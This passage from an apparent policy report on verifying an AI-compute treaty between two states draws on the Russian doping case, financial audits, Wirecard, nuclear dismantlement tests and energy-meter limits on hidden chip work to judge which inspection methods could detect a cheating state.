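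The International Olympic Committee punished individual athletes, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided 39 of their appeals in 2018. It confirmed violations in 11 cases but replaced the athletes' life bans with exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. In the other 28, it found too little evidence and annulled the penalties. The court's secretary general said this did not mean that the 28 were "declared innocent", The Durango Herald reported. Evidence that a state ran a scheme may not show who benefited from it. A treaty can avoid this difficulty by requiring State B to prove only that State A cheated, not which engineers took part.

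### The altered laboratory data

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database from 2015. It contained suspected positive tests that the laboratory had never reported. WADA wanted the original data, but the Russian Investigative Committee, a federal body that answers to the president, controlled the laboratory. In September 2018 WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension on condition that the authentic data arrived by the end of the year.

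A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December 2018 but could not agree on terms of access. That day, someone set the clock on the laboratory's server back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote the empty disk space so that the deleted files could not be recovered. Almost 20,000 more files and folders disappeared in the first nine days of January. On 8 January someone set the clock back again, then tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, entering 1 August. WADA's experts copied the data between 10 and 17 January, and someone wiped another disk while they were there.

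WADA (2019) reported that hundreds of suspected positives in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the official one. Someone had also planted messages to make it look as though Rodchenkov and two others had falsified results to extort money from athletes. Other messages had disappeared, including some that implicated a colleague who was testifying for the Russian side.

RUSADA's forensic expert objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. WADA's experts replied that deleted files they had recovered from the official data matched the copy. The laboratory's system administrator admitted changing the clock and deleting files, but called this routine maintenance. He did not appear for cross-examination. The arbitrators concluded that the alterations were "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen", and that the evidence was sufficient even without the whistleblower's copy.

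They also held RUSADA responsible, although WADA had not accused it of altering anything and it had never controlled the data. They reasoned that the system would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape penalties by blaming its government. The penalties were to last two years, not the four WADA had requested. RUSADA (2021) called the findings flawed and one-sided, and complained of being punished over data it had no access to. A treaty between states would be fairer in this respect, because the government that controlled the data would bear the penalty.

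If WADA had received a hash of the database every day from 2012, it could have proved the later alterations without a whistleblower. But hashes would not have exposed the swapping of samples, because the laboratory could have accurately recorded a negative result for the wrong urine. State B has to re-execute entries in State A's log for the same reason.

### Defences that share control

The anti-doping laboratory at the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics had a secure area, tamper-evident bottles and split samples, but Russian officials could get around all of these precautions because Russia controlled the laboratory. The same precautions would work better if rival states shared control of the laboratory.

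Under a *two-person rule*, nobody may open a monitor or handle a sampled chip alone. If both people work for State A, the rule does not stop State A from tampering. If one works for each state, State A has to recruit State B's employee before it can tamper with anything, and State B's employee cannot plant a listening device unobserved.

*Mixed-nationality teams* add witnesses from other countries, who are useful when the two states disagree about what happened during a visit. But an inspector from a neutral country may not be neutral, just as Crypto AG, a Swiss supplier of encryption machines, was secretly owned by US and West German intelligence. Each member also has to understand the work well enough to notice if a colleague is doing it wrong.

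*Rotation* makes it harder for State A to know whom to recruit. If the same two people made every visit, State A could spend the whole year trying to recruit them. Suppose instead that the inspectorate has 40 qualified inspectors, four of whom secretly work for State A, and draws two at random for each monthly visit. The chance that both work for State A is 0.8% per visit, or about 9% for at least one visit in a year. But State A could not choose which visit, and the next pair might notice anything State A had changed.

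*Split samples* need to go to different places as soon as inspectors take them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. State A's records are easy to split, because several clusters can re-run identical copies. Chips are harder, because a laboratory destroys the chip it examines, and a second chip from the same batch is not a true duplicate, since State A may have altered only one.

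### Approval by several key-holders

Some decisions, such as changing the software on State B's monitors, are too important to leave to any pair of inspectors. For these, the states can require approval from $k$ of $n$ *key-holders*. A computer can enforce this by dividing a digital key into $n$ parts, so that any $k$ of them, but no fewer, can authorise the change.

Suppose there are five key-holders and three must approve. If each is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that three or more are corrupt is

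$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

Now suppose State A nominated two of the five, and both follow its orders. State A then needs only one of the other three, and the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. The two nominees make an improper approval about 30 times more likely.

| Approvals needed | Chance of improper approval, no nominees | Chance with two State A nominees | Can the two nominees block a decision? |
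|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 100% | No |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 27% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.8% | Yes |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | Yes |

A higher threshold protects against improper approvals but makes it easier to obstruct proper ones. The states could therefore set different thresholds for different decisions. Four approvals would suit a change to the monitors' software, because if State A's nominees block it, the old software keeps running. A single key-holder should be able to report a failed check to State B, so that State A's nominees cannot suppress the alarm. Opening State A's confidential records should also require four approvals, to protect State A from a spying verifier.

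The figures in the table assume that the key-holders' failures are independent. If there were a 5% chance that State A had penetrated the office that vets all five, and could then control them all, the 0.9% would rise to almost 6%. Adding more key-holders would not help much, because the same office would vet them too. Each state should vet its own nominees, and the threshold should be chosen on the assumption that the other side's nominees will vote together.

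### Refusing named inspectors

State A can legitimately refuse some inspectors because they may be spies, as Iraq feared UNSCOM's were. But if it can refuse as many as it likes, it can increase the share of inspectors who work for it. In the example with 40 inspectors, State A could reject 30 of the 36 who do not work for it. Its four recruits would then be among the ten who remain, and the chance that a random pair both work for State A would rise from 0.8% to 13%. With five refusals, it would rise to only 1%.

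Existing agreements limit this right. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state may object to an inspector, but if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject inspectors in advance but cannot remove one from a team after receiving notice of the inspection. State A and State B could combine these rules with a fixed number of refusals a year. Neither side should have to give reasons, because explaining a suspicion might expose a state's intelligence sources.

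### Whistleblowers and interviews

Insiders may also expose a cheating state. Baker and colleagues propose both whistleblower programmes, in which employees report violations deliberately, and interviews, in which they may reveal one by mistake. Both could start sooner than most technical checks because they need no new equipment. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a state might find enough loyal accomplices and tell each of them very little.

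The chance that an insider reports a secret violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. As with the sampling of records, if each of $N$ people would report it with probability $r$, independently, the chance of at least one report is $1-(1-r)^N$. With $r=1\%$, State B would have a 95% chance of receiving a report if 300 people knew, but only a 26% chance if 30 did. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' staff. State A would try to use fewer people in a secret project, and would choose those least likely to talk. If its precautions cut $r$ to 0.1%, the chance of a report would be only 26% even if 300 people knew.

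The Russian case suggests that a secret involving many people can last for years. The scheme was running by 2011 and benefited more than 1,000 athletes, though many may not have known how it worked. The public first heard of systematic doping in December 2014, from a German television documentary. A three-year delay would be too long for State B, which has 24 months to detect a training run on 5,000 hidden chips.

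A verifier may have a better chance of finding witnesses among suppliers. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several layers of approval. If State A controls the manufacturer, these approvals cannot prevent the change, but each one adds a potential witness. State A might also need hardware security experts to defeat State B's monitors. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such experts, including graduate students, which is few enough for a verifier to interview most of the leading ones.

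State A could suppress reports by watching its employees and tampering with their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that State A regularly send all relevant staff to an office that State B has secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length would not identify a whistleblower. Staff could say whether the parts of State A's declarations about their own work were accurate, using a computer whose screen neither government could see. State A might send impostors or leave people off its list of staff, so State B would compare the list with publications and social media and test whether visitors knew their supposed jobs.

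Financial rewards and asylum could encourage people to come forward. But rewards can attract invented allegations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. State A could also send false informants, for instance to make State B waste time on innocent sites until it stopped trusting tips. State B could abuse the programme too, by pressing employees for trade secrets. If the two states agreed on the questions beforehand, employees could tell State A when an interviewer asked anything else.

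Interviews are less useful when people lie well. Several accomplices may struggle to keep a false story consistent, but a state can have them rehearse it. Baker and colleagues note that more reliable lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse the technology.

State B should use an insider's report mainly to decide where to look. It can re-run the records that the informant says are false, or count the chips at the site they name. This independent evidence would also protect a truthful informant if State A tried to discredit them, as someone in Moscow tried to discredit Rodchenkov by planting messages.

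## Comparing the standard with reasonable assurance in financial audits

Financial auditors check accounts prepared by a company's own managers, some of whom lie. Investors and courts already accept the auditors' standard of reasonable assurance, so State A and State B might want to adopt it instead of negotiating their own.

### What an auditor promises

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that more than 130 jurisdictions use. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Both require auditors to obtain *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts are free of *material misstatement*, whether from error or fraud. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), auditors do this by reducing *audit risk*, the risk of giving the wrong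 opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level", which the standard does not express as a percentage.

A misstatement is *material* if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold proportional to the company's size, such as 5% of its pre-tax profit. A proportional threshold in a treaty would let larger states get away with larger violations. If the threshold were 5% of declared chips, State A could hide 5,000 chips and would need 30 months for the forbidden run. A state with a million chips could hide 50,000 and finish the run in three months. The violation size therefore has to be a fixed amount, like the IAEA's significant quantity.

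Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), whether a fraud is material also depends partly on how it came about, so a small false entry by a chief executive may matter more than a larger clerical mistake. State B could likewise treat a small but deliberate omission from State A's log as more serious than a larger accidental one.

*Professional scepticism* means having a questioning mind and not accepting unpersuasive evidence. The PCAOB also tells auditors not to assume that managers are either honest or dishonest. State B can keep an open mind about whether State A is cheating, but it has to design its checks as if State A were cheating.

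In ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, the IAASB warns that audit procedures which detect errors may not detect fraud. Fraud by managers is harder to find than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter the records and override the controls. Even auditors who follow every rule will miss some material frauds.

The revised version applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first encounter it in the audit of their 2027 accounts. IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) requires auditors to find out how a company's whistleblower programme works and, before they finish, to judge whether they have enough evidence about the risk of fraud. The previous version let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. The new version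 omits that sentence, but ISA 200, a more general standard, still gives the same permission. Auditors therefore don't have to suspect every document, though they must investigate those they suspect are false.

### What the audit risk model leaves out

Auditors often express audit risk as a product of three probabilities:

$$AR = IR \times CR \times DR.$$

*Inherent risk* ($IR$) is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. *Control risk* ($CR$) is the chance that the company's controls would fail to stop it, and *detection risk* ($DR$) is the chance that the auditors' tests would then miss it.

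Suppose the auditors want an audit risk of 5%. They cautiously set $IR$ to 1 and judge that the company's controls would stop half of all misstatements, so $CR$ is 0.5. They can then accept a detection risk of

$$DR = \frac{0.05}{1 \times 0.5} = 10\%.$$

State A's own controls won't stop a violation that its government has ordered. State B should therefore set $CR$ to 1, which cuts the acceptable detection risk to 5%. By this calculation, if 1% of the records were false, State B would need about 300 perfect checks, compared with 230 for a company with mediocre controls, so a hostile state would be only slightly harder to audit.

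The calculation is misleading because $DR$ has a different meaning when the other side is choosing how to cheat. With $IR$ and $CR$ both at 1, audit risk equals $DR$, the chance of missing a violation that has occurred. A soundness error is also a chance of missing a violation, but it assumes the cheat uses its best strategy, while auditors may estimate $DR$ from the misstatements they expect to find.

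The formula also allows weaker checks on a more trusted party. If State B put State A's inherent risk at 0.2 and its control risk at 0.5, State B could accept a 50% chance of missing a violation. An auditor can reasonably test a low-risk client less, but State A may be low-risk only because it expects State B to catch any violation.

The most serious omission is forged outside evidence. Suppose there is a probability $F$ that State A can forge this evidence well enough to pass every test. The formula then becomes

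$$AR = IR \times CR \times [F + (1-F)\,DR].$$

If $F$ is 20% and $DR$ is 5%, the audit risk is 24%. Even perfect tests would leave it at 20%, because taking more samples from a forged source doesn't make it genuine.

### Forged confirmations at Wirecard

The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. Wirecard claimed that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that trustees held much of the money these partners earned for it in bank accounts. The accounts were supposedly at a bank in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines.

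An auditor can normally verify cash in a bank easily by asking the bank. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank, OCBC, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. The trustee looked like an outside source, but EY could check the money only through it.

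After press reports accused Wirecard of fraud, the company hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to confirm the partner business's revenues or the trustee balances. In June EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in the trustee accounts, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. The two Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents bearing their names were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

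EY called the case an elaborate fraud by many parties in several countries, and said that even extensive audit work might not uncover such collusion. Singapore prosecutors charged a director of the Singapore trustee firm with falsifying letters that confirmed balances the firm did not hold. But Martin Wambach, a special investigator for a German parliamentary inquiry, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on managers' assurances about central questions. In 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years.

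EY might well have exposed the fraud if it had asked the banks directly in earlier years. State B should also collect evidence from its source, through a channel that State A doesn't control. That will not be enough if State A controls the source. Unlike Wirecard, which could not order a national bank to lie, State A could order its power company or customs office to confirm a false figure. State B therefore needs some evidence from sources that State A doesn't control, such as a foreign chip maker's sales records, and some that doesn't rely on anyone's confirmation, such as the result of re-executing a record.

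### What a treaty can borrow

| | Audit of a company | Verification of State A |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Laws and professional standards; the auditor chooses the tests | The two states negotiate it, so State A can limit it |
| Who pays | Usually the company under audit | Each state, or a body that both fund |
| Legal compulsion | Courts and police can seize records and question managers | No court can force State A to open a site |
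| Outside records | Banks, customers and suppliers, mostly independent | Many belong to companies that State A controls |
| Penalties | Fines, prison and loss of licences | Sanctions, or the end of the agreement |
| Secrecy | Auditors read confidential records and must protect them | Inspectors may be spies, so State A shields its secrets |
| Adversary's budget | What dishonest managers can divert | Billions of dollars, plus intelligence services |
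| Cost of a missed violation | Investors and lenders lose money | State A gains a forbidden model, which State B may be unable to undo |

These differences rule out reasonable assurance as State B's standard, but several of the auditors' methods would still be useful. One is risk-based sampling, in which auditors test more where a misstatement is more likely or would do more harm. Sampling records in proportion to chip-hours, as described earlier, already works this way. State B could also check training more often than inference, as long as every record still had some chance of being selected. Another method is to make audit tests unpredictable, and the revised ISA 240 strengthens the rules on this.

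Auditors must also document their evidence so that a reviewer can see what supports each conclusion. State B could use similar records to persuade allies or to re-examine an old judgement when new information arrives. But the records might contain State A's secrets, so the most sensitive parts would have to stay at a site that both states guard.

A partner who did not work on an audit reviews its main judgements before the firm signs the report. In the United States, the PCAOB later inspects a selection of audits. State B could likewise have a second group of analysts review each finding. Those analysts should see the underlying evidence as well as a summary of it, and should be free to disagree with the first group.

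When auditors cannot get enough evidence, the PCAOB requires them to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw from the audit. A treaty needs an equivalent verdict for when State B has found no violation but has not seen enough to conclude that State A is complying. Without one, State B's inspectors might declare State A compliant because they could not justify an accusation. EY refused to approve Wirecard's accounts before it had established where the missing money was, and the company collapsed within days.

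### Where audits of AI companies stand

Audits of AI companies are much newer than financial audits. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that advocates independent safety audits of the leading AI laboratories (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). That month Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their dates for the upper levels depend on early investment, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

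| Level | What the auditors do | What could still deceive them | Expected readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months examining systems, internal documents and samples of logs, and interviewing staff | Long-running concealment or undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
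| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, altered chips or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and destructive tests of chips | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, or unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

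A financial audit falls roughly between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Financial auditors work largely from samples, as AAL-2 auditors do. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, while financial auditors are not allowed to assume that managers are honest.

Audits at the lower levels can also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but never see a riskier model that the company uses internally. Higher levels cover more of the company's systems, and AAL-3 includes an account of its computing hardware that should reveal large undisclosed training runs. Even so, Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very sceptical party to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

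Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined and well-funded cheat. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest it might one day be used to verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. They also say it "appears infeasible today", so it is still a research goal and not yet available to State B.

AAL-4 would still need changes before it could deal with State A. It relies on governments to help with enforcement and access to national security information, but State A's government is the suspect. Brundage and colleagues allow for auditors from several jurisdictions, which would help if State B chose some of them. The audit also starts from a known company. Rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for chips might lead auditors to a secret site elsewhere in the country, but only if somebody came forward. An audit budget of a few million dollars a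 year is also very small compared with the billions a state like this is prepared to spend on evasion.

The first American law to require such audits sets a much lower standard. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It goes further than the earlier laws in California and New York by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. State A's forbidden run would slightly exceed that compute threshold.

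Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment must not depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer can forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience.

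The Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but its audit clause sets no test of whether an auditor could detect a developer's lies. The Act also contains no claim that its audits would withstand deception by a state. Its definition of a developer covers individuals, companies and other non-governmental organisations, so a government training a model in its own data centre would not need an audit.

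## Testing a verification system with red teams

Before State B relies on its verification system, it can pay a red team to try to cheat the system. The two states would have to agree on the rules first, because either side could otherwise rig the result. Weak attackers would make a poor system look sound, and opponents of the agreement could demand protection against attacks too expensive for any state to carry out.

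### What makes a test informative

The red team should have everything that State A has in the threat model, including replicas of the monitors, the design documents and the help of some insiders. The threat model also includes assumptions about what State A cannot do, such as move equipment past the guards. These assumptions need separate tests, because a red team that accepts them cannot discover whether they are wrong.

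The red team should not work for the company that built the system or be seeking contracts from it. The team's report should state how much money and time it had, because failing to break a system in two weeks is weak evidence that the system is secure.

Some trials should involve cheating and others honest work, in a random order that the inspectors do not know. If every trial involved cheating, an inspector who flagged everything would get a perfect score. The report on the trials should therefore give the rates of both false accepts and false alarms. The inspectors should fix their alarm thresholds before the trials start.

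State B's standard requires a 90% chance of detection. If the inspectors caught the cheating in all of 30 independent trials, the rule of three would support a detection rate of at least about 90% for that kind of cheating. If they caught it in only 27, the observed rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

False alarms are harder to test, because the standard allows a 5% chance of a false accusation per year, and measuring a rate that low directly would take dozens of years of honest work. State B could instead run records of honest work from its own data centres through each check, count the alarms, and estimate an annual rate. The estimate would be too low if State A's honest work were more varied than State B's.

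State A needs a red team too. Its attackers would play a spying verifier and try to get secrets out through the monitors.

### Why failed attacks prove little about a state

The rule of three works for records because State B draws them at random from the log it wants to judge. A red team's attacks are not a random sample of the attacks State A might use, because the red team tries only what one group can think of within its budget, while State A can test many more in private on replicas and use only the best.

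Suppose one in 100 attack ideas would work. A red team that tries 30 independent ideas has a 74% chance of finding nothing. If State A tries 500, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. It can then rehearse that attack until it succeeds nearly every time. The red team's report of 30 failures would be accurate, but State B's chance of detecting the attack could still be close to zero.

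A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it shows that the system has at least that weakness. To show that no attack can do better than the red team's, State B needs an argument that covers every attack the threat model allows. It has such an argument for random sampling, because practice does not help State A predict a fair draw, but not for most physical devices.

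### Real and fake nuclear weapons in 1967

In 1967, the US government ran Field Test FT-34, which included active cheating, to examine whether inspectors could confirm the destruction of nuclear weapons and how many secrets they would learn in the process. The test was part of a programme begun in 1963 to find out whether disarmament measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results.

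The inspectors were American, nearly all serving military officers, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days' training. Teams of two or four examined four batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. Some teams could look only at the outside of a weapon, while others could also use radiation detectors or study X-rays. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

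| What the inspectors could use | Real weapons called fake (false alarms) | Fakes called real (false accepts) | Classified facts exposed during the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inspection only | 15% | 97% | 34 |
| Access doors and a Geiger counter as well | 10% | 60% | 41 |
| More advanced radiation detectors as well | 8% | 47% | 60 |
| X-rays as well | 5% | 38% | 112 |

With the lowest access, the inspectors judged about 48% of the weapons correctly. They would have scored 56% by calling every weapon real, since 10 of the 18 in each batch were real.

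More access exposed more secrets, but even with X-rays the inspectors accepted over a third of the fakes. In a later paper exercise, specialists from the weapons laboratories got every answer right when given the information that full access to the dismantling would provide. The agency concluded that inspectors would need such access to be reasonably certain. It also thought a specially built facility could protect most classified information, but only if inspectors were limited to looking at the weapons from outside. Coe and Vaynman later modelled this trade-off between access and secrecy, for which these tests provide measured error rates.

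The inspectors did worse in the laboratory. They performed or watched 504 operations on samples of plutonium and uranium, and plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of them. The inspectors caught seven, or about 4%, mostly because equipment had failed or a technician had made a mistake. The deception became more effective as the test went on, and a final team of three experienced laboratory scientists detected none of it. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they fully control. Russia exploited the lack of such control at Sochi almost half a century later.

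The test also showed that a seemingly small error can hide a large violation. Inspectors weighed the weapons and then the materials recovered from them. In the worst batch, one team's totals differed by 800 pounds, which was only about 3% of the batch's weight but 93% of the weight of the bomb material recovered from a batch.

FT-34 had real opponents, but its results do not establish a general detection rate. The teams' 720 judgements on weapons covered only four designs of fake. The designers intended three to become recognisable at successive levels of access and the fourth to pass at every level tested. A state could build better fakes, and its staff could practise for much longer than the 13 weeks of the main exercise.

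Such tests also take a lot of labor. FT-34 took 43 person-years, and according to a memo from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1967), the commission's staff had expected the test to be of doubtful value.

### Exercises that rehearsed inspections

Most later exercises tested whether inspections were workable but did not measure whether they would detect cheating. The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on warhead dismantlement in 2007. In exercises in 2008 and 2009 they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and British experts playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb material, and both teams had instructions to cooperate.

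According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), the 2009 visit included the first field test of its *information barrier*, a measuring device that shows inspectors only an agreed result.

The planners made the next exercise more confrontational. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) explains that they told the British hosts to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help. The hosts refused to release maps or building plans, and supplied and operated all the equipment. They let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors had expected to spend that time in the room with the weapon container, but the hosts also counted the time spent changing into protective clothing.

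A later account, the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports that the inspectors left without knowing how someone might divert material from the building. They also could not rule out the host faking a radiation reading. The hosts had instructions to demonstrate compliance, so the exercise shows how much doubt an obstructive host can create without hiding a violation, but not how often inspectors would miss one.

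The exercise also exposed a practical weakness in choosing at random between identical devices. The teams drew two sets of seals from a common stock. The inspectors took one set away to examine destructively, and the hosts fitted the other to the container. But both teams lost sight of the second set at times between the draw and the fitting. In a real inspection, State A could have swapped the seals then, and tests on the first set would not have detected the swap.

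Even an unswapped seal may offer little protection. A team under Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years attacking many kinds of seal and found a way to defeat every kind it studied, usually within minutes and with simple tools. State B should therefore treat an intact seal as weak evidence unless a red team with replicas has tried to get past that type.

The two countries later tested the information barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on reference samples in 2014. These tests let them estimate false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. The 2015 account says the remaining challenge is to interpret the device's answer for an unknown object in the field. Tests on known samples also cannot show how the device would perform against someone trying to fool it.

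The United States and the United Kingdom ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how two fictional nuclear states negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it, then finished with a visit to verify the dismantling of a warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* says one lesson was how easily something could disrupt the participants' confidence in the process.

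Two larger exercises were also closer to rehearsals than to contests, because both followed scenarios written by the organisers. In LETTERPRESS, teams from Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States practised monitoring a mock nuclear weapon. In Jordan in 2014, the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty staged a search for signs of a secret nuclear explosion. Such exercises can show that a team has the wrong equipment or too little time, but State B cannot derive a detection probability from them.

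### How much computation a power meter can miss

For AI chips, Kimpson and colleagues combined an attack with a worst-case calculation. They asked how much hidden work State B could miss if it measured only the electricity a chip used.

In this threat model, the prover controls the work, the data, the number formats, the clock speed and the chip's idle state. The verifier reads a meter outside the chip and assumes that the prover cannot forge the meter's readings and that the prover ran the declared work. A red team would have to test the first assumption separately, by attacking the meter. Re-execution or proofs would have to support the second.

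Their result, $\beta$, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the chip's capacity in the declared number format over the same period. A $\beta$ of 0.1 means that the prover might be hiding work equal to a tenth of that capacity. $\beta$ can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.

Energy and time both limit hidden work. If the declared work takes up a share $h$ of the chip's capacity, then

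$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + e_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right].$$

Here $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least that a hidden one might use. The term $e_0$ is the uncertainty about the chip's background power use, spread over all the operations the chip could perform. The first expression in the brackets converts the energy the verifier cannot account for into hidden operations. The second is the capacity the declared work leaves free, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the hidden format runs.

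On an NVIDIA A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a declared operation and at least 0.51 for a hidden one. The uncertainty about background power was 41.2 watts, which makes $e_0$ about 0.13 picojoules. With $\gamma = 2$, the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 1.09 + 0.13}{0.51} \approx (1-0.42) \times 2 \approx 1.16.$$

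The meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This is an upper limit, and there may be no single workload that reaches it. The attack mentioned earlier hid 0.41 times the declared capacity, so the true maximum is at least that. At the level of declared work used in that attack, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.72. Reporting only the red team's best result would have made the meter look considerably better than the calculation does.

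The verifier can lower the upper limit if it learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share ($\beta$) |
|---|---|
| The energy reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
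| The chip's background power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Without the clock speed, which verifiers cannot yet observe, re-running the work leaves $\beta$ at about one. The third row depends on what State A chooses to hide, so State B would need a separate reason to believe it. (The figures of 66% and 23% given earlier are for hidden work in a format suited to training.)

If the lowest value held for all 100,000 of State A's chips, the meters could still miss work equal to that of 5,900 chips, almost 12 times the 500 that State B can tolerate. In a whole data centre, State A could also choose how to spread its work among the chips, so the share of work missed might differ.

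Even the upper limit of 1.16 depends on the test conditions. The researchers could not control the chip's clock speed, and a state that could might be able to hide more work. They also measured energy with a sensor on the chip, while a real verifier would use an external meter, whose readings would include cooling and power losses. Tests on three more A100s gave values within 2–3% of each other, but the researchers tested no other model of chip.

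### Who should see the results

Publishing an attack lets other researchers check it and helps designers fix the flaw, but it also teaches the attack to State A. If State B keeps the attack secret, allies and legislators have to take its word that the system works, and State A has little reason to believe that honest work will pass. The US government classified its report on FT-34 as secret, so at the time it could not openly use the findings to reassure the Soviet Union or anyone else.

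Daley proposes that the states agree on the threat models before testing, disclose who paid for it, have independent teams repeat the work, and report confidence intervals. They could publish some of the tests in full. For the more sensitive ones, a panel that both states trust would keep the methods secret and release the conclusions with their ranges of uncertainty. For State A's system, the public results could include how much the attackers spent, how many honest and cheating trials took place, and how often the inspectors were wrong in each kind.

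Daley expects this to make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical controversy whenever an agreement is close. He concedes that it will fail if the states distrust the panel or its handling of their secrets.

A joint panel would also show State A's experts which attacks work. State B should therefore wait to deploy the system until the designers have fixed any known flaws and the panel has tested it again. State B should also keep its own red team and never share that team's findings with State A. The joint tests would give the two states a common baseline, and State B could use its private results to judge whether it needs more checks.

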